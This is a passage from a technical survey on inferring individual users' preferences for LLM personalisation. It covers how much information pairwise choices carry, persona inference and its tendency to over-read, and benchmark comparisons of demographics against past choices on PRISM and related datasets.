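Suppose the user had instead written, "I like short answers." For a fair comparison, assume the statement is no more reliable than the choices, so it names the user's real preference 80% of the time and otherwise names one of the other five at random. This one statement raises the probability of "wants short" to 0.80.

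| Hypothesis | Before any evidence | After one choice | After two choices | After the statement alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants short | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Wants long | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Wants blunt | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Wants warm | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Wants technical | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Wants plain | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

The statement is more informative because it picks out one hypothesis from six, whereas the choice only splits them into two groups of three. Information is measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. As Hwang and colleagues note, a choice between two options can give at most one bit. In this example, the first choice gives 0.28 bits and the statement gives 1.40.

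The gap widens as the answers differ in more ways. If they differed on ten qualities rather than three, one choice would leave "wants short" at 0.08, while an equally reliable statement would still raise it to 0.80. Real statements can also be vague or apply only in some situations, which the example leaves out. "Short" could mean two sentences or two paragraphs, and Ines might not want a short answer about a contract she is about to sign.

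More choices help only if they distinguish between the hypotheses. If the user's second choice had been another short, blunt, technical answer over a long, warm, plain one, the probability of "wants short" would have risen only to 0.31. More choices like this could never raise it above one third, because "wants blunt" and "wants technical" explain them equally well.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a general version of this limit. Suppose two possible worlds produce the same observations but call for different actions. A procedure that relies only on those observations must act the same way in both worlds, so its chances of being right in each add up to at most one. In at least one of the worlds, it will therefore be wrong at least half the time, however long the record. The result still allows for learning what people prefer, because a reliable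 statement can distinguish the worlds, as can an intervention such as showing the user a short, warm answer next to a long, blunt one.

### A plausible reader for either answer

One choice can have many reasons, as Balepur and colleagues observed. If someone asks what to eat tonight and the two answers are "Pizza!" and "Go eat steak", a user might prefer the pizza answer because it allows a vegetarian option, because it is enthusiastic, or because it is shorter. LLMs are good at explaining choices, which can hide this uncertainty. In the same study, LLM-written personas nearly always led a judge to the intended answer.

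Balepur and colleagues tested nine LLMs on 300 comparison pairs from each of four datasets, which covered advice questions, Reddit posts, conversations with an assistant, and memory aids for learning vocabulary. For each pair, the LLM wrote one persona to suit the chosen answer and another to suit the rejected one. In one example, about taking brownies to a cake sale, most people preferred the direct answer, which would suit a user who values simplicity. A practical user might prefer the rejected answer because it also explains how to package the brownies.

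Three PhD students rated 80 personas written by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. They found the personas for both chosen and rejected answers plausible, but thought those for rejected answers would describe somewhat fewer people. Balepur and colleagues also asked LLMs which answer they preferred, then showed them both personas and asked again. The LLMs switched answers in 36% of the cases where they had first picked the chosen answer and in 49% of those where they had first picked the rejected one.

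Balepur and colleagues left out unsafe answers and Reddit replies with fewer than ten upvotes, because only people with harmful aims would prefer some of those answers. Bad answers would probably have been harder to defend than the ones they kept.

The 91% accuracy of the Llama 405B personas shows that they fit the answers, but it cannot show that they describe the people who chose those answers. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that they have no ground truth for this, because the datasets do not record anyone's reasons. In the pizza example, personas of a vegetarian, an enthusiast and a person in a hurry could all pass the test, and at least two of them could be wrong about the actual user. The personas were least accurate for the memory aids, where the LLM had to work out why an aid had helped someone learn. For specialised subjects like this, Balepur and colleagues suggest asking people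 for their reasons when collecting their choices.

A longer record of choices rules out some explanations but not all. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) had an LLM propose principles that might explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output", then tested every principle on the other pairs and discarded those that did not help predict the choices. This removes explanations that fit only one pair, but two principles that favour the same answers will both survive. Findeis and colleagues call the final list a "lossy" summary of the choices, and not the only possible one.

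### More than what?

A comment is harder to interpret than a choice because it has no rejected alternative to compare it with. On the renovation forum, Ines wrote, "Fine, but what does it cost to run in January?" Her comment is much shorter than a typical chatbot answer but may be about average for the forum. A system needs a baseline for comparison before it can infer that she wants more brevity.

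Li and colleagues faced this problem when they built AlignX from Reddit replies. With no rejected reply's score to subtract, they call the exact preference direction of a comment "intractable" and compare the comment with the middle of the scale instead:

direction_j = sign(score_j(comment) − (L + 1) / 2)

AlignX scores each comment on a quality using three levels, so the middle level is 2. It treats a score above the middle as a wish for more of that quality, a score below as a wish for less, and a score at the middle as neutral. A majority vote over the user's comments then decides the direction of the preference.

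The midpoint makes the calculation possible, but it is the same for every forum and topic. A sarcastic comment reveals little about a user's preferences on a forum where everyone is sarcastic, but quite a lot in a support group for new parents. AlignX gives both comments the same score if their wording is equally sarcastic. This rule can also conflict with the one for comparison pairs. When a user prefers one very blunt reply to another, the pair is neutral on bluntness, but either reply on its own would count as a preference for more bluntness.

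Sometimes a system can reconstruct the missing alternatives. *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026) does this for web browsing by telling an LLM what the user saw on the page and what they chose. Each explanation the LLM proposes must cite an option the user passed over. Nobody can do this for most comments, because the other things Ines might have written never appeared on a screen.

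A reply to a chatbot can be an exception. Guan and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about quantum computing, calls the explanation too theoretical, and asks for examples from business or daily life. The chatbot's first answer provides the comparison, and the user has said how the next answer should differ from it.

Even with a perfect reference point, a comment would show how a person writes, which may not be how they like others to write to them. Ines might write a ten-word question and want a careful answer with sources. A beginner might use plain words because they don't know the technical ones, and be asking to learn them. Matching a user's style makes more sense when an LLM drafts emails in that user's name.

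AlignX cannot be used to measure how often people's writing and reading tastes differ, because the writing of its artificial users always resembles the replies they are supposed to prefer. Li and colleagues concede that people may behave differently on Reddit and with an LLM, but they expect the underlying preferences to be the same. That may be true of an interest in parenting, but it is less likely to be true of sarcasm, which many people enjoy on a forum but few want from a chatbot when they ask for help with a sick child.

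### Topic, circumstances and good answers

A user's choice between two answers about heat pumps may reflect the topic more than the user's general preferences. Balepur and colleagues point out that a user might want short answers about news and long ones about food, which a single pair of answers could not show. Guan and colleagues add that a user's preference for one quality can depend on another. For example, a user who normally likes concise answers may want more detail when the answer is highly professional.

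Collecting more choices doesn't necessarily reveal whether a preference is general or specific to a topic, because users pick their own questions. If Ines asks only about heating and always chooses the short answer, she may like short answers in general or only about heating, and her record fits both equally well. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes this as confounding, because the user's aim influences both the question and the choice of answer. The problem disappears when the type of question is random, but a chatbot cannot assign its users random questions.

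A single choice also leaves the strength of a preference uncertain. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) notes that one choice by a personalised agent can reflect a strict rule, a mild preference or a condition of the task. The same is true of a person's choice. If Ines picks a short answer, she may never read long ones, may slightly prefer short ones, or may have had only two minutes before a site visit. *EpiPersona* (2026) prompts an LLM to find a lasting preference behind a choice and to return nothing if it cannot reasonably infer one.

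Finally, people often choose an answer because it is better, so their choice may reveal little about their tastes. Suppose the short heat-pump answer is correct and the long one contains an obvious error. This gives the short answer a reward advantage of 3 for any user. Ines's taste in length adds 1 to that advantage if she likes short answers and subtracts 1 if she likes long ones. By the Bradley-Terry formula, she picks the short answer 98% of the time if she likes short answers and 88% of the time if she likes long ones. If the two tastes were equally likely before she chose, her choice raises the probability that she likes short answers from 50% to only 53%. If the answers had been equally good, the same choice would have raised it to 73%.

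An unpopular choice is much more informative. If Ines had picked the long answer despite its error, the probability that she likes long answers would have risen to 87%. But such choices are rare by definition, and some are accidental.

Much of the available data seems to record preferences that most people share. Li and colleagues examined pairs from PRISM, the collection of ratings from 75 countries, and found that most reflected combinations of widely shared values, such as friendliness and empathy. Eldagla and colleagues' results on Community Alignment, the five-country dataset, are consistent with this. A direction shared by all users raised accuracy by about three points over the original reward model's 64%, while the user-specific part of the model lowered it by 0.07 points. The shared direction worked almost equally well for 60 people whose choices were not used to fit it. A system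 that learns from such data will mostly learn what makes an answer good in general, even if it stores the result in a separate profile for each user.

### Reading too much into weak evidence

The LLM that inferred preference directions for the preference-bridged model on AlignX filled in much of a user's profile from a handful of comments, where a careful system would have left most of it blank. Li and colleagues compared its directions with the correct ones and reported precision, the share of the directions the LLM assigned to a category that belonged there, and recall, the share of the directions in that category that it found.

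| Direction | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive (wants more) | 35.73 | 87.27 |
| Negative (wants less) | 41.60 | 82.90 |
| Neutral | 92.06 | 68.22 |

The LLM missed few real preferences but reported many that did not exist. If the figures are read as simple counts, it reported about 244 positive directions for every 100 real ones, of which 87 were right and 157 were wrong. It was nearly always correct when it called a direction neutral, but it did so too rarely.

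A modest tendency to over-read can produce figures like these, because a user is neutral on most of the 90 qualities. Suppose a user wants more of ten qualities and not of the other 80. An LLM correctly identifies nine of the ten, but also infers a preference from faint hints for one in five of the others, which adds 16 false positives. Its recall is 90%, but the user wants more of only nine of the 25 qualities it identified, so its precision is 36%.

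Ines's forum comment contains many faint hints. "Fine, but" could suggest low agreeableness, the question about cost an interest in finance, and the subject an interest in home decor. Each guess is defensible on its own, and Balepur and colleagues' results suggest that an LLM will usually find plenty of them.

Averaging several comments may not remove the LLM's misreadings. When the preference-bridged model receives several examples, it scores a positive direction as 1, a neutral one as 0.5 and a negative one as 0, then averages the scores. If the LLM misreads one of four neutral comments as positive and reads the other three correctly, the average is 0.625. If the cut-off is below 0.625, that one misreading adds a false preference to the profile.

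The true precision may be somewhat higher than the table shows, because AlignX takes the correct directions from the two replies in the test case. If a comment shows that the user loves painting but neither reply involves painting, "likes painting" counts as an error even though it is true. It would still not help in choosing between those replies.

A system can require more evidence before it infers a preference, but it will then miss some real ones. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) describes a process that deliberately generates too many interpretations, up to three for each action a user takes on a platform. It keeps an interpretation as a long-term preference only if enough of the user's other actions support it, with a threshold of 20 for explicit evidence and 50 for implicit evidence. Caution can also leave a profile too vague to be useful. *PREDICT* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues,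 2024) found that LLMs often infer broad, generic preferences from what users do. For example, "likes clear and helpful answers" is probably true of Ines, but also of nearly everyone else.

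## How many choices does it take to learn a preference?

A system that waits for more evidence before it infers a preference needs to know how much would be enough. Information theory sets a minimum. A choice between two answers reveals its maximum of one bit only if both answers were equally likely beforehand and the user never slips. Real users misread an answer, tap the wrong one or decide in a hurry. If chance flips a share e of their choices, each choice can reveal at most

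1 − H(e), where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

H(e) is the part of the bit lost to noise. When noise flips 20% of choices, H(e) is 0.72, so each choice provides at most 0.28 bits.

A full profile can hold far more than that. AlignX, the dataset built from Reddit replies, describes each user by 90 preference directions, each with three possible values. If the directions were independent and the three values equally likely, a profile would contain 90 × log₂ 3 ≈ 143 bits. Ryan and colleagues note that a personalised reward model often has only 5 to 15 pairs per user.

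| Choices flipped by chance | Most bits per choice | Most bits from 15 choices | Fewest choices for 143 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 15.0 | 143 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 8.0 | 269 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 4.2 | 513 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 1.8 | 1,202 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 0.4 | about 4,900 |

Raising the share of flipped choices from 20% to 40% cuts the information in each choice by a factor of nearly ten. The table's figures are optimistic because they hold only if every choice splits the remaining possibilities evenly. For example, the system learns very little when a user picks a short answer over a long one for the tenth time.

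### Why the real task is smaller

Fifteen choices can't determine 90 independent preferences, but people's preferences are correlated and unevenly distributed. Most users are neutral on most qualities. If a user has an 80% chance of being neutral on each quality and a 10% chance each of being positive or negative, describing their profile takes 83 bits instead of 143. Correlations reduce this further, since someone who wants technical depth will often want precise terms too. If a system has learned from other users that people fall into eight equally common types, identifying a new user's type takes only three bits. Three error-free choices could provide them, but at least 11 would be needed if chance flips 20% of the choices.

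*FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) tested a very similar case. GPT-4o wrote four answers to each of 100 questions and simulated eight users, who covered every combination of child-friendly or expert, concise or detailed, and humorous or impersonal. GPT-4o also identified 20 features on which the answers differed, using the questions and answers but not the users' choices. The system then had only 20 weights to learn for each user.

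The system picked the user's preferred answer on 75.3% of unseen questions after learning from their choices on 50 questions, with Phi-4-Mini-Instruct scoring the features. Guessing would give 25%, because each question has four answers. Thonet and colleagues also fine-tuned a whole reward model for each user, starting from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. It reached 99.8% on the questions it had trained on but only 70.9% on new ones, so it had largely memorised the choices. The first system, which has 20 weights, kept its accuracy with as few as 16 questions. But a choice among four answers can carry two bits, so 16 of them may give up to as much information as 32 choices between two answers.

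Chen and colleagues tested POPI, which trains one LLM to summarise a user for a second LLM, on three more groups of simulated users. The table gives alignment accuracy for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct after training on 20,000 examples from each dataset.

| Dataset | How users differ | Pairs per user | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | Sentiment and conciseness of reviews | 4 | 95.76 |
| ELIX | Five levels of education | 4 | 80.14 |
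| Roleplay | Detailed, varied personas | 8 | 72.36 |

The model predicted roleplay users least accurately, even though they supplied twice as many choices. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the eight pairs, which cover many topics and often have little to do with the parts of the persona that matter. The number of choices a system needs therefore depends on how varied its users are and on whether the choices reveal how those users differ.

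In all these tests, the researchers built the shared structure into the users. A system for real people has to learn that structure from other people's data, and what it learns may not fit everyone. If it has learned eight types of user, it will probably treat someone of a ninth type as if they belonged to the nearest of the eight.

### What the training loss measures

POPI's training loss can be split into the error of the model that uses a summary and the information in the summary itself. Let c be the user's choice between two given answers to a prompt x, and z the summary of the user. P is the true probability of a choice, and P_θ is the probability implied by the generator, the model that writes the answers. The loss is the average of −log P_θ(c | x, z). Chen and colleagues rewrite each term as

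−log P_θ(c | x, z) = log [P(c | x, z) / P_θ(c | x, z)] + log [1 / P(c | x)] − log [P(c | x, z) / P(c | x)]

The true probabilities on the right cancel, which leaves the expression on the left. Averaging over users and pairs gives

L = KL(P ‖ P_θ) + H(c | x) − I(c; z | x)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the generator's probabilities are from the true probabilities given the summary, and is zero when they match. H(c | x) is the uncertainty about the choice for someone who knows the prompt and the answers but nothing about the user, and training cannot change it. I(c; z | x), the mutual information, is how much the summary reduces that uncertainty.

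Suppose half of all users pick the short answer 80% of the time and the other half pick the long answer 80% of the time. Without a summary, each choice is a coin toss, so H(c | x) is 1 bit. A summary that identifies the user's group provides 0.28 bits. If the generator gives the favoured answer a probability of 70% instead of 80%, its error adds 0.04 bits, and the loss is

0.04 + 1 − 0.28 = 0.76 bits

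A perfect generator would lower the loss to 0.72 bits. A lower loss would require a summary with more information about the choice, which is impossible if the remaining 20% of choices are pure noise.

A summary that is true of nearly everyone, such as "likes clear and helpful answers", barely lowers the loss. A summary also cannot add information that the user's record lacks, a limit known as the data-processing inequality.

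The two training problems remain linked after the split because, as Chen and colleagues point out, the summary also affects the generator's error. Training can therefore favour summaries that suit one particular generator. They saw this with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on ELIX. When they alternated between training the summariser and the generator, the summaries grew from 223 to 2,048 tokens, and their accuracy with the original generator fell from 69.44% to 57.79%.

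### From accuracy to information

Published studies rarely report mutual information, but Fano's inequality gives a minimum for it. If a model predicts choices from z and is wrong in a share e of cases, the uncertainty left after seeing z can be no more than H(e). When both answers are equally likely to be the preferred one, the starting uncertainty is 1 bit, so

I(c; z | x) ≥ 1 − H(e)

AlignX meets this condition because Li and colleagues chose at random which reply in each pair to label as preferred. Their in-context model, based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had an alignment accuracy of 91.44% with descriptions, so the descriptions held at least 0.58 bits of information about each test pair. Its 59.63% accuracy with comments implies at least 0.03 bits. Accuracy was thus 32 percentage points higher with descriptions, but the guaranteed minimum information was more than twenty times greater.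 An unknown part of the 0.58 bits is there because the LLM that wrote the descriptions had access to the correct answer.

Both figures are lower bounds on the information present, which can be much larger. Suppose a user history indicates the right answer with 60% reliability on every pair. It provides 0.03 bits per pair. If a history instead determines the right answer for one pair in five and gives no information about the rest, a model that guesses on the rest also scores 60%, but the history provides 0.20 bits per pair.

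A weak model can also leave information unused. Liu and colleagues reached 75.03% accuracy on AlignX histories with trained summaries and a Qwen3-8B judge, which raises the minimum estimate of the information in these histories to 0.19 bits per pair.

These figures also apply to one test pair at a time. A user's history might reveal a great deal about their taste in humour but be no help in predicting which of two answers about tax they would prefer.

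### Do predictions improve with more choices?

Ryan and colleagues gave a Llama 3.3 70B judge a persona and examples drawn from 2 to 15 of a user's past choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous LLMs. The judge's accuracy rose fairly steadily, by about 0.8 points per added choice, and five choices were enough to beat the same judge with no information about the user.

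Few users contribute to the upper end of this curve, because each point includes only those with at least that many pairs, and the dataset's 131 users have a median of seven. The trend must also level off, since another 50 pairs at the same rate would take the judge past 100%.

Ryan and colleagues used Chatbot Arena for this test because 15 pairs there may cover 15 different subjects. In PRISM, the collection of ratings from 75 countries, the median user has 22 pairs but only 14 different prompts, spread over five conversations. A user who ranks four answers in a single set of ratings produces six pairs, but four answers have only 24 possible orders, so the six pairs together carry at most 4.6 bits of information.

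A system that asks its own questions sometimes needs fewer choices, especially if it only has to find one good answer. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) tests a method that selects an answer from a fixed pool. On one dataset, the method's win rate rose from 52% with no questions to 85% after an average of five. On another, it rose from 41% to 86% after an average of 34.

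### Useful guesses, uncertain weights

Predictions can improve long before a system knows any single preference with confidence. Bayesian Pairwise Merging, a method described in *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), illustrates this. The researchers train one version of a model for each of several rewards, such as readability or coherence. They then use Bayes' rule to turn a user's choices into a probability distribution over the weights the user puts on those rewards. The average of that distribution sets how much of each version goes into the user's merged model.

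Shen and colleagues prove that n choices can inform at most n directions in the space of weights. With L rewards there are L − 1 directions, because the weights must add up to one. Their radiology task has 29 rewards, so ten choices leave at least 18 of the 28 directions without direct evidence. The number may be higher, since two choices between answers that differ in the same way inform only one direction. For the remaining directions, the system must rely on its prior, which is what it assumes before seeing any choices.

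Shen and colleagues tested whether the method's uncertainty estimates were accurate, using simulated users who met all its assumptions. For each weight, the method gave a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. They divided the weights by a "temperature" that measures how random a user's choices are. The results are averages over three tasks.

| Source of the range | True value inside, 10 choices | Average width, 10 choices | True value inside, 25 choices | Average width, 25 choices |
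|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Pairwise Merging | 88.9% | 0.176 | 89.2% | 0.191 |
| The prior alone, ignoring all choices | 89.8% | 0.171 | 89.9% | 0.171 |
| Maximum likelihood, with no prior | 53.1% | 11.144 | 61.6% | 8.974 |

The method's ranges contained the true value about as often as they should, but so did ranges computed without the user's choices, which were slightly narrower. Even 25 choices had not narrowed the method's range for the typical weight. Shen and colleagues point out that the choices could still have shifted the estimates. Without a prior, the ranges were over 40 times as wide and still missed the true value much too often.

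The merged models were still useful. With only ten choices, simulated users preferred them to an equal mix of all the versions in each of the three tasks. With 100 choices, they preferred the merged models in 91.7% of decided comparisons for radiology summaries, 77.1% for image captions and 64.3% for stories. A model can please a user without separating the user's preferences. If Ines, the hypothetical engineer from Porto, keeps choosing answers that are both short and plain, the system can give her short, plain answers without identifying which of the two qualities she cares about.

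However, at 100 choices, the simulated users preferred the maximum-likelihood models to the more cautious Bayesian ones in 72% of decided comparisons for radiology summaries, 55% for captions and 57% for stories. The Bayesian weights varied less from one sample of choices to another, but the prior also pulled them towards an equal mix that these users did not want.

The choices were less noisy than most real users' choices. Qwen models played the users, and Shen and colleagues kept a choice only if it stayed the same when they swapped the order of the answers. The only human tested was one of the researchers, who followed two written personas.

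### When more choices do not help

Real users' choices can fail to improve predictions even in large numbers. Eldagla and colleagues' method, Reward Basis Decomposition, splits each user's weights into a part shared by the whole population and a personal adjustment:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u

Setting δ_u to zero shows what the personal part contributes. Eldagla and colleagues fitted the shared part on data from 140 people in Community Alignment, the five-country dataset, then froze it and learned only δ_u for 60 new people. The table gives pairwise accuracy on unseen pairs.

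| Choices from each new user | Shared weights only (%) | With personal adjustment (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.64 | 65.40 | −1.24 ± 1.29 |
| 10 | 66.64 | 65.50 | −1.14 ± 0.97 |
| 25 | 66.64 | 66.30 | −0.34 ± 0.36 |
| 50 | 66.64 | 66.11 | −0.53 ± 0.34 |

With five or ten choices, the adjustment mostly fitted noise. With 25 or 50, it did less harm but never worked better than treating the new person as average. Among the original users, the personal part brought no gain, even for the 141 people with at least 200 pairs each. Removing the penalty that kept the adjustments small did not help either.

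With only 15 pairs per person, the method recovered the preference that Eldagla and colleagues planted in PRISM. But that preference was easy to detect because it split users into two opposite groups, and a system needs only one bit to identify a user's group. The method could easily miss a mixture of ten mild preferences with the same 15 pairs.

This makes the rising curve from Chatbot Arena harder to interpret. A judge can learn about a user from examples of their choices, but it can also learn what people on the site like in general. Predicting a user's choices from someone else's record is one way to separate the two. On PRISM and Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues found that a user's own reward direction predicted no better than a random other user's. In the study's artificial population, the user's own direction was 40 points better. The datasets and models differ, so the Chatbot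 Arena gain may still come from learning about the individual user, but a rising curve alone can't establish that.

Very high accuracy on real choices is also suspect. Eldagla and colleagues found a formatting error in the public code for LoRe, an earlier method that also gives users weights on shared reward directions. The code stored preferred answers as plain text and rejected ones as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could spot the rejected answer without knowing anything about the user. After they corrected the error, accuracy on unseen pairs fell from about 98% to 59%, no better than the original reward model. LoRe's developers indicated in correspondence that the error had affected their published results.

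### A description as a starting estimate

A new user has made no choices, so the system must start from an assumption. It can treat the user as average, as Eldagla and colleagues do with their shared weights, or start from a description of the user and correct it as the user makes choices.

Suppose Ines's request for "brief answers" makes it 90% likely that she really does want short answers, and that her choices follow her true preference 70% of the time. The odds that she wants short answers start at 9 to 1. Each short answer she picks multiplies the odds by 7/3, and each long one divides them by the same amount:

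odds = 9 × (7/3)^(short choices − long choices)

If she keeps picking long answers, the estimate changes as follows.

| Long answers chosen in a row | Chance she wants short answers, starting from her request | The same, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 50% |
| 1 | 79% | 30% |
| 2 | 62% | 16% |
| 3 | 41% | 7% |
| 5 | 12% | 1% |

Ines's request outweighs two contrary choices but not three. If the request was accurate, it let the system learn her preference from fewer choices, because without it she would have to pick three short answers in a row before the estimate passed 90%.

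The same arithmetic converts any description into an equivalent number of choices. A description that makes a preference 90% likely is worth log 9 / log(7/3), or about 2.6 choices, and one that makes it 99% likely is worth 5.4. If knowing Ines's occupation raises the probability only from 50% to 55%, it is worth about a quarter of one choice. A weak description can help a little on the first day, but a handful of informative choices will outweigh it. A system that trusts a description too much will need many more choices to correct a mistake.

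Shen and colleagues compared the two sources for their simulated users. In one method, the LLM gpt-oss-20b set the weights directly from the user's full persona. The other, Bayesian Pairwise Merging, used only the user's choices. With 100 choices, users preferred the outputs of Bayesian Pairwise Merging in 60% of decided comparisons for radiology summaries, 72% for captions and 59% for stories. With 500 choices, the figures were 82%, 76% and 72%. Learning from choices worked better even though the persona was the text that defined the user, perhaps because it is hard for an LLM to turn a paragraph of prose into as many as 29 numerical weights. Starting with the weights set from the persona and updating them with the choices might have worked better than either method alone, especially with few choices.

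A starting estimate should come from evidence other than the choices used to update it. An LLM wrote Ines's profile, "likes concise, practical explanations", after reading her past choices. Suppose it had read only her choice of the short heat-pump answer. Counting that choice once raises the probability that she wants short answers from 50% to 70%. If the system starts from the profile and counts the choice again, the probability rises to 84%, even though the system has learned nothing new.

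## Do demographics or past choices better predict what real people prefer?

A short list of demographic attributes is the easiest description of a user to collect, but it usually predicts their preferences less well than their past choices do. In most tests on PRISM, a collection of ratings from people in 75 countries, demographics raised an LLM judge's accuracy by about a point or less, while the same people's past choices raised it by two to four points. Neither gain is large, and models that had learned what PRISM users like as a group usually did better than the judge with either kind of information.

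### How PersonalRewardBench selects people and pairs

Ryan and colleagues built PersonalRewardBench (not to be confused with *Personalized RewardBench*) by applying three filters to data from PRISM and Chatbot Arena, the website where people compare two anonymous LLMs. The first filter keeps only users with at least five comparison pairs. The second uses GPT-4o-mini to decide whether two reasonable people could disagree about which answer is better, which rules out questions like "What is 2+2?" GPT-4o-mini was right on 83% of the examples the researchers had labelled by hand. The third has five LLMs judge each pair in both possible orders and keeps the pair only if they disagree. A unanimous verdict suggests that one answer is plainly better, or that the user picked a nonsensical one by accident or as a joke.

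The filters reduced Chatbot Arena from 13,383 users to 131, with 1,338 pairs, and PRISM from 1,396 users to 723, with 16,705 pairs. Judges given no information about the user score only slightly above 50% on the remaining pairs, because the filters remove most of the pairs that can be predicted without it. One of the five LLMs used for filtering, Llama 3.3 70B, is also a judge in the main experiment, so its score without user information is low partly because of the filtering.

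Ryan and colleagues assigned 40% of users to training, 10% to validation and 50% to testing. They also split each user's conversations by date. The first half served as the user's record, the next 20% helped select the most useful parts of that record, and the last 30% supplied the test pairs. The judge therefore had to predict later choices from earlier ones, as a deployed system would.

### What the judges scored

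Chatbot Arena has no demographic data, so the comparison uses only PRISM's 378 test users. One judge received eight attributes of the user: age, gender, education, employment status, marital status, religion, country of birth and country of residence. Others received one of three kinds of behavioural evidence: notes an LLM had made on the user's earlier conversations, a selection of the user's past choices, or a persona that SynthesizeMe, the researchers' own method, inferred from those choices. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with 95% margins of error of about ±1.25 points.

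| What the judge received | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 51.65 | 52.80 | 54.35 |
| Demographics | 54.95 | 54.06 | 53.89 |
| Notes on earlier conversations | 50.86 | 54.17 | 54.20 |
| Selected past choices | 51.70 | 54.93 | 57.76 |
| Persona | 51.12 | 53.66 | 53.84 |
| Persona and selected past choices | 51.52 | 53.30 | 56.99 |
| Persona, with instructions from the 70B model | 52.21 | 54.95 | – |
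| The same persona and selected past choices | 52.09 | 55.24 | – |

With the 70B model, past choices predicted preferences 3.87 points better than demographics, which did no better than having no information about the user. Ryan and colleagues conclude that a developer who can collect only one of the two should collect past choices.

With the 3B model, demographics did better, reaching 54.95% against 52.21% for the best version of SynthesizeMe. With the 8B model, the best version of SynthesizeMe was 1.2 points ahead, but the margins of error overlap. A small model may not be able to infer much from a handful of past choices. If so, the advantage of behaviour would depend on having a model that can interpret it.

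The prompts also differed. The demographic judge had to answer straight away and state its confidence, whereas the others first reasoned and speculated about the user. If reasoning makes a 3B model worse at this task, part of the demographic judge's lead comes from skipping that step rather than from demographics. Another difference favoured SynthesizeMe, which tried ten sets of past choices for each user and kept the set that worked best on that user's validation pairs, while the demographic prompt had no such tuning.

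The margins of error may be too narrow. The fine-tuned reward models in the same study have margins about 1.4 times as wide, as would be expected if the judges' scores counted every pair twice, once in each order. If the judges' margins were that wide, the 3B results for demographics and SynthesizeMe would overlap, but the 70B results for demographics and past choices still would not.

The 70B result therefore stands, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the one drawn from it. The persona alone scored 53.84% and the notes 54.20%, about the same as demographics, although both came from the user's behaviour. Only the judges given actual choices did clearly better.

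Newer models improved little on these scores. SynthesizeMe raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on PRISM from 56.51% with no user information to 57.76%, GPT-4o-mini's from 56.07% to 58.90%, and Qwen3-32B's from 56.22% to 56.74%. Ryan and colleagues did not report a demographic condition for these models.

### The same comparison with more even conditions

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *P-GenRM* while developing a reward model that writes out its scoring criteria. They used the PRISM part of PersonalRewardBench and added each kind of information to the judge's prompt. The figures are percentage accuracy, with standard errors over five runs.

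| What the judge received | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 52.04 ± 0.54 | 54.02 ± 0.83 |
| Nothing, but instructions to reason first | 52.58 ± 0.85 | 54.09 ± 0.64 |
| Demographics | 52.96 ± 0.59 | 54.21 ± 0.56 |
| Past choices | 56.24 ± 0.48 | 57.11 ± 0.76 |
| SynthesizeMe | 54.70 ± 0.87 | 58.19 ± 0.61 |

Past choices beat demographics by 3.3 points with the 8B model and 2.9 with the 70B model. Demographics added less than a point in both cases. These results support Ryan and colleagues' conclusion better than their own table does, because the past choices here were not picked by a separate search for the most useful examples, and the advantage also appears in the smaller model.

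In a preliminary experiment on a 15% sample of PRISM, Zhang and colleagues compared more kinds of user description, with OpenAI's o3 as the judge. It scored 62.42% with no user information, 63.34% with demographics (this time including ethnicity and English proficiency), and 63.22% with a self-description, such as a few sentences about valuing honesty and trust. It scored 64.02% when it first inferred a persona for the user, and 64.24% with the users' own requirements for an answer. These scores aren't comparable with those in the table, since o3 scored only 56.34% with no user information in the main experiment, but the order is similar, with the inferred persona 0.7 points ahead of demographics.

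It is less clear what the judges learned from the past choices. Unlike a list of attributes, a history gives the judge examples of the task, showing which answers a PRISM participant preferred. Most participants share many of those preferences, so a judge could improve by learning, for example, that people in this dataset dislike refusals, without learning anything specific to the user.

One result suggests that the user's own record matters. P-GenRM, the trained reward model, can score an answer using the preferences of similar users instead of the user's own. With Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 65.32% on PRISM using the user's own record, but 57.65% using the records of eight similar users. If the record helped mainly by showing what everyone likes, other people's records should have worked nearly as well. However, P-GenRM had inferred the similar users' preferences from conversations on other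 subjects, so the resulting criteria may have suited the new question badly. Eldagla and colleagues, using a different method, had found that a PRISM user's own reward direction predicted no better than a random other user's.

### A trained model that knows nothing about the user

Ryan and colleagues also support their conclusion with three earlier methods that learn from users' choices: Group Preference Optimization, Variational Preference Learning and the Pluralistic Alignment Framework. All three beat the demographic judge of the same size, by 0.2 to 4.2 points. But these methods were trained on PRISM data, while the demographic judge was only prompted, so the training may explain some or all of their lead.

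An ordinary reward model shows how much training can matter. Trained on pooled choices, with no information about individual users, it scored 61.66% at 3B, 64.29% at 8B and 63.50% at 70B. It beat every prompted judge in the comparison and all three earlier personalised methods. It could also learn from more data, since its data was not limited to users with a long enough history. Adding SynthesizeMe personas changed its accuracy by −0.13, −1.18 and +0.53 points, all within the margins of error.

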